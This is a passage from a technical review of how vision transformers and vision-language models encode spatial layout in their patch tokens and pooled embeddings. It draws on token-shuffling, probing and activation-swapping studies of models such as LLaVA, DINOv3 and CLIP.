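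Neither method can establish format without further evidence. Take the pixel array *x* and the mixed array *z* = *Mx* from the earlier example, in which every entry of *z* depends on all sixteen pixels. Any prediction that a linear model makes from *x* with weights *a*, it can also make from *z*:

$$a^{\top}x=\tfrac{1}{16}(Ma)^{\top}z$$

The distance between two images also differs between the arrays only by a constant factor, since $\|z-z'\|=4\,\|x-x'\|$. Similarity analysis based on straight-line distances would therefore treat the two arrays as equivalent, although only the pixel array has parts that stand for places. *How can deep learning advance computational modeling of sensory information processing?* (2018) makes the general point that accurate linear predictions show shared information but do not reveal the form of a neural representation.

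To test for layout, researchers could modify the study to find which cells of the feature map best predict each voxel's activity, then compare those cells' positions with the location of the voxel's receptive field. If voxels that respond to the upper left of the visual field are best predicted by cells at the upper left of the map, the model and the brain share a layout as well as information.

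## Spatial layout in transformer patch tokens and pooled embeddings

In a vision transformer, any patch token can take in information from any other at every layer. Each token keeps its position in the sequence throughout, but it may come to represent another part of the image or the whole image. Training therefore determines whether the output tokens still form a spatial map. A pooled embedding has no separate slots for locations, so it must encode any spatial layout in another way.

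### How position enters the tokens

Self-attention ignores order, so the layout has to come from the position signal. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) points out that for identical patches, such as two pieces of blank wall, only this signal can guide how their tokens interact with others.

The position vectors that Dosovitskiy and colleagues add at the input become part of each token, so later layers can read or overwrite them. These learned vectors fit only one grid size. If an image grows from 224 to 512 pixels across, its grid of 16-pixel patches grows from 14 × 14 to 32 × 32, and the missing vectors must be interpolated from the old ones in two dimensions. This interpolation and the cutting of the image into patches are the only steps where the designers build in two-dimensional structure by hand.

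Rotary embeddings work inside the attention step instead, and make each score depend on the offset between two tokens. Take one pair of components from the vectors *q* and *k* that attention compares, for tokens at positions $p_i$ and $p_j$. With *R* for a rotation and ω for a fixed rate, the score is

$$(R_{\omega p_i}q)^{\top}(R_{\omega p_j}k)=q^{\top}R_{\omega(p_j-p_i)}k$$

In two dimensions, some pairs of components rotate according to the patch's row and others according to its column. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a family of encoders, trained on images without labels, that give each patch coordinates between −1 and 1. Training randomly rescales these coordinates by a factor between 0.5 and 2 so that the network works at different resolutions.

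A rotary model adds no position vector to its patch tokens, but the tokens can still pick up their absolute positions. A token at the left edge has no neighbours on its left, so it divides its attention differently from a token in the middle, much as zero padding reveals the border in a convolutional network. *Mutual Enhancement Between Global Tokens and Patch Tokens* (2026) reports that nearly half of the patch tokens its selection method picked were at the left and right edges, and that this bias persisted for images without content. It infers that edge tokens mostly carry position. A position probe could test this more directly.

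### Localisation by layer

Early evidence on whether tokens stay local came from image classifiers. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) measured how far each attention head reaches. In the lowest layers, some heads attended to nearby patches and others to the whole image, while in the highest layers all heads attended globally. Large models trained on 300 million images learned to attend locally in their early layers, but those trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images didn't, and they performed much worse.

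Even so, tokens in the final block were most similar to the image patches at their own locations, although tokens at the edge also resembled other edge patches. The cells of a ResNet's last feature map were much less specific to their locations, which is surprising because convolutional networks have locality built in. Part of the reason is that each transformer layer adds its result to what the token already holds, so a trace of the original patch can survive to the end. The other part is that the ResNet classified from the average of its cells, which trains every cell to describe the whole image, whereas the transformer used a separate class token. When Raghu and colleagues trained a transformer to classify from the average of its tokens, localisation in the higher layers got worse, and a single token identified the image's category about as well as all of them together.

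*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) tracks position itself. It splits the token at slot *p* for image *x* into three parts:

$$f^{(p)}(x)=\mu+\mu_{\mathrm{pos}}^{(p)}+\mu_{\mathrm{con}}^{(p)}(x)$$

Here μ is the average over all images and slots, the second term is the average token at slot *p* minus μ, and the third is what remains for this particular image. The study compared a supervised transformer with DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, each with 12 layers. A linear probe could identify a token's slot almost perfectly in the early layers of both, but only about 20% of the time in the last ones, which is still far above chance with 196 or 256 slots. DINOv2 kept position readable for longer, especially in layers 5 to 8.

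The shape of the position terms is more informative about format. In DINOv2, the position terms formed a slightly bent sheet at every depth, with neighbouring slots next to each other. In the supervised model, they had collapsed almost to a line by layer 5. The distances between slots on DINOv2's sheet come from the network's own activations, as the distance condition requires. It's less clear how much the network relies on those distances, since interactions involving content contributed most to the attention scores in both models.

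Patch tokens can retain their spatial layout even when a position probe scores low, because each token keeps its index in the sequence, and any method that treats the output as a grid can recover position from that index. For the output to serve as a map, each token must describe its own patch.

### High-norm tokens and registers

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) found that about 2% of the output tokens in a large DINOv2 model were vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These tokens became distinct around layer 15 of 40, appeared only after a third of training, and occurred only in the three largest of six model sizes. They were mostly in plain background areas, where a patch looks like its neighbours.

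Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on normal and high-norm patch tokens. The probe predicted the correct patch position for 41.7% of normal tokens but only 22.8% of high-norm ones, and its average position error was more than six times as large for high-norm tokens. High-norm tokens were also worse for reconstructing the pixels of their patch, but they were much better for identifying what the whole image showed. Using one randomly chosen token from a photograph, a classifier recognised the type of aircraft 79.1% of the time if the token was high-norm and 17.1% if it was normal. The model seems to have learned to identify dispensable patches and use their tokens to store global information.

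On a depictive reading of the grid, these tokens are gaps in the map, and they occur mostly in empty regions, where the coverage condition matters most.

Darcet and colleagues gave the model somewhere else to put the information by adding a few learned tokens, called registers, which belong to no patch and which the model discards at the end. This eliminated the high-norm patch tokens. Adding registers to DINOv2 raised the score of a method that finds objects using patch similarities from 35.3% to 55.4% on one dataset, though the method did slightly worse when registers were added to an encoder trained on captions. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traced the high-norm tokens to a small set of neurons and found that registers added after training worked about as well as trained ones. In transformers that generate images, registers also absorb global content and, according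 to *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026), make the patch tokens more spatially coherent.

*Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) warns that when a model has registers, the class token may draw its summary from them instead of from the patches. If so, researchers could no longer trace information in the pooled embedding back to places in the image.

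### Dense features in long training

*DINOv3* describes a second problem, which registers did not solve, in a model with seven billion parameters. The model kept getting better at classifying images throughout training, but segmentation from its patch tokens got worse after about 200,000 steps and eventually fell below its early level. At 200,000 steps, the tokens most similar to a given token lay in a compact region around it. By 600,000 steps, many irrelevant patches were also similar to it. The patch tokens had also become more similar to the class token, which suggests that global information was spreading into all of them.

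The remedy, Gram anchoring, holds the similarities between places steady. Let $X_S$ be a matrix with one row per patch token, each scaled to length 1, and $X_G$ the same matrix from an earlier version of the model, whose tokens were still local. Training adds the penalty

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Gram}}=\left\|X_SX_S^{\top}-X_GX_G^{\top}\right\|_F^2$$

Each entry of $XX^{\top}$ is the similarity between two patches, so the penalty preserves how parts of an image relate to one another but lets the tokens themselves change. The channel correlations used for artistic style, by contrast, sum over positions and lose the spatial layout. On the segmentation benchmark ADE20k, the average overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 50.3% to 55.7%, while ImageNet accuracy barely changed, from 88.2% to 88.0%.

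Better segmentation doesn't guarantee that tokens are local in every sense. In *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a training objective used by both DINOv2 and DINOv3, in which the model predicts the tokens of hidden patches. They tested separately whether a linear decoder could recover a patch's colours and textures from its token, and whether the token could be matched to the right place. For the matching test, they cropped a tenth of an image, enlarged the crop, and checked whether each of its tokens had its best match in the full image inside the cropped region.

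In a base-sized model, adding the objective lowered matching accuracy by 16.9 percentage points, to 24.8%, but left appearance about as easy to recover as before. In larger models, matching improved by 3 to 4 points, while appearance became harder to recover from the last layer. Gram anchoring raised the base model's matching accuracy to 30.1%, or to 40.8% when the earlier model had trained without the objective, but did not consistently improve matching in a larger model. A token can therefore contain its patch's appearance without being distinctive enough to identify a location, and a probe for patch content alone would not detect this lack of distinctiveness.

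### Encoders trained on captions

Contrastive encoders such as CLIP learn by pulling an image's embedding towards that of its caption and away from those of other captions. That objective scores only the pooled embedding, so it does little to keep patch tokens local. *DINOv3* compares five frozen encoders on tasks that use the patch tokens directly. Two of them, SigLIP 2 and PEcore, learned from captions, and the other three learned from images alone.

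| Encoder | Segmentation (ADE20k) | Matching points across views (NAVI) | Tracking in video (DAVIS) | Object discovery (VOC 2007) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEcore | 38.9 | 39.9 | 49.8 | 14.2 |
| SigLIP 2 | 42.7 | 49.4 | 62.9 | 20.5 |
| Web-DINO | 42.7 | 55.0 | 69.5 | 26.1 |
| DINOv2 | 49.5 | 60.1 | 76.6 | 55.6 |
| DINOv3 | 55.9 | 64.4 | 83.3 | 66.1 |

The caption-trained encoders do worst overall, but training on images alone isn't enough for good patch tokens, since Web-DINO only ties with SigLIP 2 on segmentation. The models also differ in size and training data, and the comparison uses only their last layers. These tasks require precise outlines and matches, so an encoder could do badly on them and still have a grid good enough to show which of two objects is on the left.

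### Two mirror-image scenes

Suppose an image has two patches, with a ball in the left one and a box in the right one, and a second image has the same patches swapped. If the token for the ball is (1, 0) and the token for the box is (0, 1), the average is (½, ½) for both images.

It doesn't help to add a third component that gives the token's position, −1 for left and +1 for right:

$$\tfrac12\big[(1,0,-1)+(0,1,1)\big]=\tfrac12\big[(0,1,-1)+(1,0,1)\big]=\left(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0\right)$$

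The average still shows that there is one ball, one box, one thing on the left and one on the right, but not which was where. It can preserve the layout only if a token combines its object with its position. For example, a fourth component could be the product of the first and third, which is −1 for a ball on the left, +1 for a ball on the right and 0 for the box. Its average is −½ in the first scene and +½ in the second. The small network that a transformer applies to each token can compute something like this product, but it will learn to do so only if training favors it.

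A class token can also distinguish the two scenes by giving the patches different weights when it averages them. If the left patch has a weight of ¼ and the right patch ¾, the first scene yields (¼, ¾) and the second (¾, ¼). Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026), in *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, found this mechanism in small models trained on rows of ten pixels with captions such as "17 is on the left of 19". In a one-layer encoder, one attention head gave more weight to whichever object was further right, and the other heads tended to give more weight to the one on the left. This weighting came from an interaction between the class token's embedding and the pixels' position embeddings. When Yamamoto and colleagues removed the interaction term, accuracy at telling left from right fell to near chance.

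The head that favours the right-hand object assigns it a role, "the thing on the right", which is more like an entry in a description than part of a picture. It does not indicate how far apart the objects are.

### Left and right in CLIP-style embeddings

The toy models show that contrastive training can teach left and right, but full-sized encoders have mostly failed to learn the distinction. In *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) introduced What'sUp, a benchmark of 820 photographs of household objects. The photographs come in sets of four that differ only in the position of one object, such as a mug on, under, left of or right of a table. For each photograph, a model chooses among four captions that differ only in the preposition. People got every item in a sample right, while two versions of CLIP scored 31.0% and 26.1%, where guessing gives 25%.

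Kamath and colleagues also did arithmetic on the image embeddings. Subtracting "mug under table" from "mug on table" and adding "bowl under table" should give a result closest to "bowl on table". This worked 9% of the time for prepositions and 61% for colours. One likely cause is the training data, since only about 0.2% of the captions in a large public dataset contain a spatial preposition.

A wrong caption choice doesn't show where the information went missing. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *Discarded or Unreachable?*, tested ten contrastive encoders, including three sizes of SigLIP 2, and located two separate failures. Their method compares the embedding *z* of an image *I* with that of its mirror image *FI*:

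$$z^-(I)=\tfrac12\big(z(I)-z(FI)\big)$$

Any linear readout that distinguishes an image from its mirror image has to use this component. On What'sUp photographs, a probe on this component identified left or right with 77% to 99% accuracy. But all ten encoders were at chance when they had to use a caption to choose between a photograph and its mirror image. The direction separating "left" captions from "right" captions was nearly perpendicular to the direction separating the images. A search through a million captions found a pair that worked moderately well for one encoder, at about 68%, and none for the other nine.

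The second experiment pasted two objects onto a plain background and rotated their arrangement in steps of 90 degrees. The two horizontal arrangements therefore filled the same positions and differed only in which object was on which side. The pooled embeddings distinguished horizontal from vertical arrangements almost perfectly. For nine of the ten encoders, however, none of the probes Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained, including nonlinear ones, could reliably identify which object was on which side.

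The two-patch example suggests why the experiments differ. Only one object moves in the What'sUp photographs, so recording that something is on the left may be enough. When the objects swap places, the embedding has to record which one is on the left, and a sum of objects and filled positions can't record that. This would also explain why the pooled embeddings were at chance on a set of cluttered photographs, which have something on both sides.

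The patch grids of the same encoders did retain the arrangement. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou multiplied each patch's vector $p_j$ by its horizontal coordinate $x_j$ and averaged the results:

$$X=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}x_j\,p_j$$

For the ball and box, this gives (−½, ½) in one scene and (½, −½) in the other. With a second average for height, the method identified all four arrangements with 81% to 99% accuracy, without any training. In a search over 118,287 photographs, it raised the accuracy of ranking an image with the correct left–right arrangement above one with the reverse from about 52% to between 81% and 96%. Caption-trained tokens therefore preserve the approximate positions of objects, though they may represent outlines poorly.

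Captions account for part of the difficulty. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) reports that CLIP's text encoder keeps 98% of the signal for colour words but only about half of the signal for spatial relations, and that a wider text encoder doesn't help. More relational captions may not help much either. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained 24 models from scratch on natural images, including some models whose training captions all contained a true spatial relation, and left–right accuracy stayed at 50%. Yamamoto and colleagues used a far simpler world, with little to learn besides the relation. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) argues formally that a joint space for images and text can't accurately represent both locations and relations. The argument concerns the similarity score, so it doesn't rule out recovering both with a different method of reading the embeddings.

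### The checklist applied to both

| Condition | Patch tokens | Pooled embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | One token per patch, except high-norm tokens | No parts for places |
| Locality | Good early on; at the end it depends on training | No |
| Distance | Position terms in DINOv2 keep neighbours together; those in a supervised model do not | No |
| Coverage | Yes, with holes where high-norm tokens replace background | No |
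| Divisibility | Roughly: a block of tokens shows its region, mixed with context | No |
| Use | Depends on what reads the grid | Image search uses the vector, but captions mostly can't reach left and right |

The What'sUp photographs show clearly that layout can be decodable without being depictive. A probe decodes left and right from the pooled embedding with up to 99% accuracy, yet no part of the vector represents the left side of the image. The average weighted by column is an even clearer example. It supports accurate searches for "a dog to the left of a sofa", but it stores a single value for the horizontal balance of whatever object the query names, much like a coordinate in a list.

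A grid of tokens can also work as a map when the tokens' contents don't reveal their positions. In the last layers of DINOv2, a probe usually can't identify a token's position in the grid from its contents, but the token may still describe its own patch, and its place in the grid gives the patch's location. A test that only decodes positions from the tokens' contents would underestimate how well such a grid works as a map.

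The evidence is weakest on whether the spatial layout is used. Segmentation tools and the column-weighted average both treat the tokens as a grid, but researchers supplied the rows and columns. These methods show that the output can serve as a map at roughly patch resolution. As with a convolutional feature map, whether the tokens are depictive depends on which network processes them.

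## Whether the language model uses the grid of image tokens

In a vision-language model, a language model built for text reads the grid of patch tokens. Researchers test whether it uses the arrangement of the tokens by shuffling them and checking which answers change.

### From rows and columns to a sequence

Counting from zero, the patch in row *i* and column *j* of LLaVA-1.5's 24 × 24 grid takes place

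$$n=24i+j$$

among the image tokens. The rotary embeddings in the language model make attention depend on the offset between two places, which is 24 times the difference in rows plus the difference in columns. An offset of 23 can therefore mean two things. It separates the first and last patches of a row, and it also separates a patch from the one diagonally below it to the left. The last patch of a row is one step from the first patch of the next, although they lie on opposite sides of the image. The language model can tell these cases apart only if it has some way of knowing where the rows end.

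Alam, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Reasoning is Not a Free Lunch*, partly blame this flattening for poor spatial reasoning. They compared versions of LLaVA with different encoders and with two-dimensional position signals, and found that both choices affect spatial behaviour but neither fully solves the problem. *Circle-RoPE* points out that flattening also puts some parts of the image closer than others to a word in the question, merely because of how the sequence is arranged. *From Bias to Balance* (2025) reports that models often give inconsistent answers when the same content moves to another part of the image, and traces this to the language model's position embeddings, not to the vision encoder.

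The language model can get an image token's position in the image from the token's place in the sequence, from the position number (or position id) that sets its rotary angle, and from its content. LLaVA numbers the tokens in the order they arrive, so shuffling them just before the language model scrambles both their order and their numbers. Shuffling doesn't change the vectors, so if the encoder has recorded in a token's vector that it came from the top left corner, that information is still there.

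If shuffling the image tokens doesn't change accuracy, either the model reads positions from the tokens' content or the task doesn't require them. If accuracy falls, the model was probably relying on the tokens' order or position numbers, though the drop could also come from the input being unfamiliar. Testing a second task with the same shuffle helps to rule out unfamiliarity if accuracy on that task doesn't fall.

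### Shuffling and compression in LLaVA-1.5

In *Beyond Semantics*, Qi and colleagues (2025) shuffled the image tokens of LLaVA-1.5, which lowered the model's accuracy on four standard benchmarks by only 0.2 to 2.7 points. Compressing the 576 tokens into one lowered it by at most 8.5 points. A single token has no arrangement, so most of what these benchmarks measure can't depend on the grid.

Qi and colleagues caution that standard benchmarks let a model answer many questions from the objects it recognises and from common sense. For example, if asked whether the lamp is above or below the table, "above" is a good guess for any picture. They therefore made a synthetic test of coloured shapes without such shortcuts, and shuffling the image tokens sharply lowered accuracy on it.

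The small losses also partly reflect a low starting point. LLaVA-1.5 correctly answered only 56.6% of the two-dimensional questions in CV-Bench, a standard benchmark. Those about left and right or above and below have two options, so guessing would get about half of them right. The model may have had little spatial ability to lose. On the synthetic test, it correctly answered 71% to 80% of the questions about absolute position but only 34% to 39% of those about relative position.

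### Embedding norms

Qi and colleagues explain the weak effect of order by the lengths, or norms, of the vectors. In LLaVA-1.5, image tokens enter the language model with vectors roughly 10 to 100 times as long as those of text tokens. They argue that such long vectors would produce enormous attention scores, so training teaches the model to scale these scores down, and image tokens end up with a small share of attention. Let $\alpha_j$ be the share that a word gives to image token *j*, $s_j$ the score behind it, and φ the rotary angle that encodes position. Then

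$$\frac{\partial \alpha_j}{\partial \varphi}=\alpha_j\left(\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial \varphi}-\sum_k \alpha_k\frac{\partial s_k}{\partial \varphi}\right)$$

If $\alpha_j$ is small, a change of position can alter it only slightly.

The formula is correct, but it describes absolute changes. Dividing both sides by $\alpha_j$ gives the relative change, which doesn't shrink with the share. Image tokens could receive only 10% of a word's attention in total, with nearly all of that going to the left half of the picture. The first step of the argument is also doubtful, because Vicuna, LLaVA's language model, rescales every token's vector to a standard length before each attention step. Length could still matter because each layer adds its output to the token's vector, and an addition of a given size changes a long vector's direction less than a short one's. A long image token would therefore take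 on new information about its position more slowly.

To test this explanation, Qi and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5 with image vectors scaled to the length of text vectors. Accuracy rose from 56.6% to 59.3% on the synthetic test and from 56.6% to 59.9% on CV-Bench. Adding features from intermediate encoder layers, which contain more spatial detail, raised the synthetic score to 64.8%, but the CV-Bench score fell to 58.7%. Vector length therefore seems to have some effect, but the larger gain on the synthetic test came from putting more spatial information into the tokens.

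### Finding objects after a shuffle

A task that requires exact positions gives a very different result. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, asked two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and the newer InternVL-3.5 for the coordinates of a box around a named object. They scored each box by its overlap with the correct one, measured as the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. The localisation score is the percentage of boxes whose overlap passes a threshold, averaged over thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. For comparison, the models also listed the objects in each picture.

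The test set contained 2,248 objects in everyday photographs. To exclude objects that a model could guess from the background, Schaumlöffel and colleagues painted out each object. They kept only those that all three models recognised in the original photograph but did not report in the altered one. They then shuffled either all the image tokens or only those that overlapped the object.

| Task and model | Original order | All tokens shuffled | Object's tokens shuffled |
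|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation, LLaVA-1.5 7B | 35.3 | 1.9 | 35.3 |
| Localisation, LLaVA-1.5 13B | 47.0 | 0.3 | 45.2 |
| Localisation, InternVL-3.5 8B | 72.6 | 4.7 | 37.7 |
| Classification, LLaVA-1.5 7B | 58.1 | 62.4 | 58.4 |
| Classification, LLaVA-1.5 13B | 65.3 | 67.0 | 65.2 |
| Classification, InternVL-3.5 8B | 83.3 | 81.2 | 83.2 |

The full shuffle nearly abolished localisation but left classification about as good as before, so the models could still use the shuffled tokens but had lost the position of each one. Any information about position that remained in the tokens' content was far from enough to draw a box.

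Shuffling tokens within the object lowered LLaVA's score slightly but InternVL's by almost half, though Schaumlöffel and colleagues describe the loss as slight. The reason isn't clear, but InternVL's boxes may be more precise to begin with, leaving more precision to lose. Each token in its overview of the image covers a patch one-sixteenth of the image's width, and a token at the object's edge may record where within that patch the object ends. Moving the token to the middle of the object would spoil this detail, and a small error is enough to fail the threshold of 0.9. Separate scores for the three thresholds would show whether the shuffled boxes were slightly off or badly wrong.

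### Why the two results are compatible

Both studies used LLaVA-1.5, so the difference can't come from the model alone. The tasks explain most of it. Shuffling did little harm to classification in the localisation study or to the standard benchmarks in Qi and colleagues' study. Performance on the synthetic test fell, as expected, because that test can't be solved without position information.

*Grounding-Aware Token Pruning* (Chien, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests one model on both kinds of task. The paper studies pruning, which discards some image tokens to save computation. Common methods keep the tokens ranked most important and renumber them, so they lose their original positions and often their order. When Chien and colleagues scrambled or shifted the position numbers in LLaVA without removing any tokens, accuracy barely changed on GQA, a test of general questions about images, but fell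 steeply on RefCOCO, where the model has to draw a box around an object described in words.

Pruning image tokens had the same effect. LLaVA's accuracy on RefCOCO fell from 56.1% to 15.3%, and recovered to 51.4% when the remaining tokens got their original position numbers back. In MiniGPT-v2, discarding 1% of the tokens lowered accuracy on GQA by less than one point but lowered it on RefCOCO from 87.4% to 18.6%, a drop probably too large for the missing tokens alone to explain.

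Long image vectors may weaken the influence of position on ordinary questions, but these results show that they don't prevent LLaVA-1.5 from using position numbers when it has to produce coordinates.

Compression that causes mild losses on some tasks also causes large losses in localisation. *CAR* (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5 with an average of 64 tokens kept at their original positions, and the best pruning method retained only 59.0% of the model's accuracy at drawing boxes. Pruning seems to affect the size of the box before its location. *Rescuing Your Pruning* (2026) reports that one level of pruning in LLaVA-OV-1.5 cut the share of acceptable boxes on part of RefCOCO from 62.5% to 12.5%, while the share of boxes with their centre on target fell only from 94.6% to 80.8%. Further training raised the share of acceptable boxes to 77.1%, so the remaining tokens still contained enough information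 for a model trained to use it.

### Enlarging an object in the grid

Schaumlöffel and colleagues also made objects larger without changing the picture. They copied random tokens from inside an object into the slots around it, adding a border one or two tokens wide. In LLaVA-1.5, an object that fills 6 × 6 slots is 84 pixels across. A one-token border expands it to 8 × 8 slots, equivalent to 112 pixels across. The border contains parts of the object in random places, so a face may have an eye below the mouth.

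When one layer was added, the predicted boxes best matched the correct boxes enlarged by one layer, and when two were added, they best matched the correct boxes enlarged by two. Schaumlöffel and colleagues call this containerization, meaning that an object's tokens together mark out its extent, largely regardless of how its parts are arranged inside.

Experiments that replace tokens support part of this account. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced all of an object's tokens with an average image vector, the smaller LLaVA's localisation score fell from 35.3 to 5.9. Replacing the same number of random tokens left it at 35.1. Replacing only the tokens at least two layers inside the object made almost no difference, as expected if the edges determine the box. But those inner tokens were only about 1% of the image, and a small object has none, so this result is weaker evidence than the padding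 experiment. Replacing the tokens with unusually long vectors, which the previous section described as holes in the map, lowered the score by at most half a point.

Pylyshyn objected that larger mental images activated a different part of the visual cortex rather than a larger one. In the token grid, a larger object does occupy a larger area, and in the padding experiment the model's answer about the object's size depended on that area. The copied tokens came from the original, smaller object. If each token had carried the object's size in its content, the copies would have carried the old size, and the box should have stayed the same. On this interpretation, which Schaumlöffel and colleagues don't discuss, the grid represents size by area, which early brain scans failed to show for mental images.

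However, it passes only in part. A box consists of four numbers, and the model could obtain them by finding the highest, lowest, leftmost and rightmost tokens that look like the object. A list of tokens labelled with rows and columns would be enough for that, without using the slots in between. Placing a single copied token some distance from the object could test this. If the box stretches to include it, the model is probably using only the outermost tokens. If the box grows only when the slots in between are filled as well, the filled area itself matters. Random copies of existing tokens add no detail, so the experiment also doesn't test the explanation that Pylyshyn was attacking, in which a larger area makes details easier to find.

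### Position by layer

The tokens contain little information about their own positions by the time they leave the encoder. Chien and colleagues trained a linear probe to identify each token's position at several depths of LLaVA's encoder. The probe was right 98.4% of the time at layer 1, 61.9% at layer 12, 7.3% at layer 17 and 2.6% at layer 23, whose output goes to the language model. Random guessing among the 576 positions would be right 0.2% of the time.

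Using 50,000 images, Schaumlöffel and colleagues trained separate linear probes for a token's row and column at every layer of the encoder, at the projection that connects the two networks, and at every layer of the language model. Probe performance fell through the encoder, started low in the language model and then rose quickly. It peaked around layers 12 and 13 in the two LLaVA models and at layer 7 in InternVL. In the LLaVA models, blocking attention to an object's tokens harmed localisation most at these same layers, which suggests that the language model uses the rebuilt position signal.

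At the projection, the probes could still identify the four corners of the image. Later, they were most accurate at the corners and more accurate than average at the boundaries between rows. Schaumlöffel and colleagues infer that the language model uses the corners to locate approximate "line breaks", and uses these to work out the two-dimensional layout. That would resolve the ambiguous offsets, since the model could use the row ends to distinguish a diagonal neighbour from a patch at the far side of the same row.

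The inference is plausible, but the probes alone don't establish it. LLaVA's grid always has the same size, so a token's place in the sequence fixes its row and column. The row can be predicted from a rough estimate of how far along the sequence the token is. Predicting the column is harder because tokens in the same column recur every 24 places, so success there would be better evidence that the model has divided the sequence into rows. It would help to see the two results separately. One could test the corner cue directly by replacing the corner tokens with ordinary background tokens, keeping the order the same, and checking whether the boxes shift.

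InternVL has to combine several grids because it receives a small overview of the whole image as well as enlarged tiles. Removing an object's tokens from the overview lowered the model's localisation score by 36.4 points, compared with 9.7 points when they were removed from the tiles. The overview seems to provide most of the layout and the tiles most of the detail, especially for small objects.

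### Left and right in newer models

In some newer models, enough of the encoder's position signal survives to determine answers about left and right. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) mirrored the column numbers that the encoder gives to the patches, without changing the pixels. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-4B and InternVL3-2B then gave the same answer as for a mirrored image on 84% to 93% of CV-Bench's left–right questions. Before the change, their answers matched those for a mirrored image on only 6% to 20% of the questions.

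By contrast, mirroring either the order of the tokens in the language model or their position numbers changed at most about 3% of left–right answers in these models. Mirroring the position numbers is a weak test for Qwen2.5-VL because it hardly changes the rotary angles, but it changes them substantially in InternVL3-2B.

The match with the mirrored image is partly due to disruption, since any disturbance can flip an answer when there are only two options. Shifting the encoder's columns by half the grid also flipped about 80% of the answers that the models had got right for both the original and the mirrored image. The four-option questions in What'sUp are more informative because a disrupted answer could also change to "on" or "under". On those questions, mirroring moved 72% to 95% of the answers that had been right for both images to the opposite side.

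When Cui, Yang and colleagues removed the column signal from the encoder, left–right accuracy fell to about 50%. The order of the tokens was still intact, so the language models evidently couldn't use it to compensate, at least not without further training. Among the few questions that two of the models still answered correctly for both versions of the image, mirroring the tokens' order and numbers together changed about 30% of the answers, so the order and numbers may contribute weakly.

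This is harder to reconcile with the collapse of localisation in InternVL-3.5 after a full shuffle. A mirror keeps each row together and in its place, while a full shuffle destroys the rows. A left–right question also needs only a coarse comparison, whereas a box needs exact coordinates. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, mirroring the encoder's columns produced the box for the mirrored image 57% of the time, compared with 4% for mirroring the language model's column numbers. The second edit is weak, however, so this comparison is inconclusive. Testing both edits on boxes in InternVL would be more informative.

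Models differ in how they divide spatial processing between the vision encoder and the language model. Cui, Prakash and colleagues found that Pixtral's language model appears to construct the ordering of objects itself, with little contribution from the encoder. It can then attach this ordering to the words for the objects, where the information no longer has to be laid out as a grid.

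## Location codes attached to objects and words

When someone asks a vision-language model "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?", the model computes its answer at the last token of the prompt, so layout information has to get there from the image tokens. On the way, the words "dog" and "cat" in the question pick up a location code (some papers call it a spatial ID), a component of the word's vector that varies with where the object is in the image. When the model compares the two animals' positions, they may be in a format closer to a list of coordinates than to a picture.

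### Swapping activations between mirror images

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, ran models on a photograph and on its mirror image, with the same question both times. At one layer, they replaced some activations from the first run with those from the second and let the model finish. If *P* is the probability of the answer that is correct for the original photograph, the effect of a swap at layer ℓ is

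$$\text{shift}_\ell=\frac{P_{\text{original}}-P_{\text{swapped at }\ell}}{P_{\text{original}}-P_{\text{mirrored}}}$$

A shift of 0 means the swap changed nothing, and a shift of 1 means the model answered as it would for the mirror image.

Swapping the image tokens had a strong effect in early layers and almost none after the middle ones. Swapping all the text tokens had the opposite pattern. Swapping only the words for the two objects had an effect in a narrow band of middle layers, and swapping the same number of other words had less effect. Information about the layout seems to move from the image tokens to the object words, and from there to the rest of the text.

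As a control, Kang and colleagues swapped in activations from a recoloured image, and the measure fluctuated between about −20 and 20. This control adds little because recolouring hardly changes the answer to a left–right question. The formula therefore divides by a number close to zero and would be unstable whatever the swap did.

Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) provide better support in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*. They gave Qwen3-VL-4B conflicting information by replacing the question's text tokens at every layer with those from a run on a different image. On questions about spatial relations, the answer followed the text tokens 98% of the time for synthetic images and 91% for photographs. When the model had to name an object, the answer followed the image tokens at least 96% of the time. So spatial relations reach the answer through the question's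 text tokens, but not all visual information does.

### Extracting a code for each location

To isolate the codes, Kang and colleagues pasted pairs of rendered objects onto random backgrounds, with each object in one cell of a 4 × 4 grid. Let $\phi_o(i,j)$ be the vector of the word for object *o*, at some middle layer, when the object is in row *i* and column *j*. The code for that cell is

$$\Delta(i,j)=\frac1N\sum_{o}\Big[\phi_o(i,j)-\bar\phi_o\Big],\qquad \bar\phi_o=\frac1{16}\sum_{i,j}\phi_o(i,j)$$

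Subtracting the object's own average removes whatever the vector contains about dogs in general, and averaging over *N* objects removes remaining quirks. The horizontal direction *h* is the average difference between the codes for two columns in the same row:

$$h=\frac1{24}\sum_{i}\sum_{j_1>j_2}\Big[\Delta(i,j_1)-\Delta(i,j_2)\Big]$$

The rows give a vertical direction *v* in the same way. Kang and colleagues plotted the sixteen codes along these two directions, and the codes formed a rough 4 × 4 grid, with the vector for the word "left" near the codes for the left side. The codes were similar when the question asked only whether the objects were in the image, and when the objects were larger or smaller.

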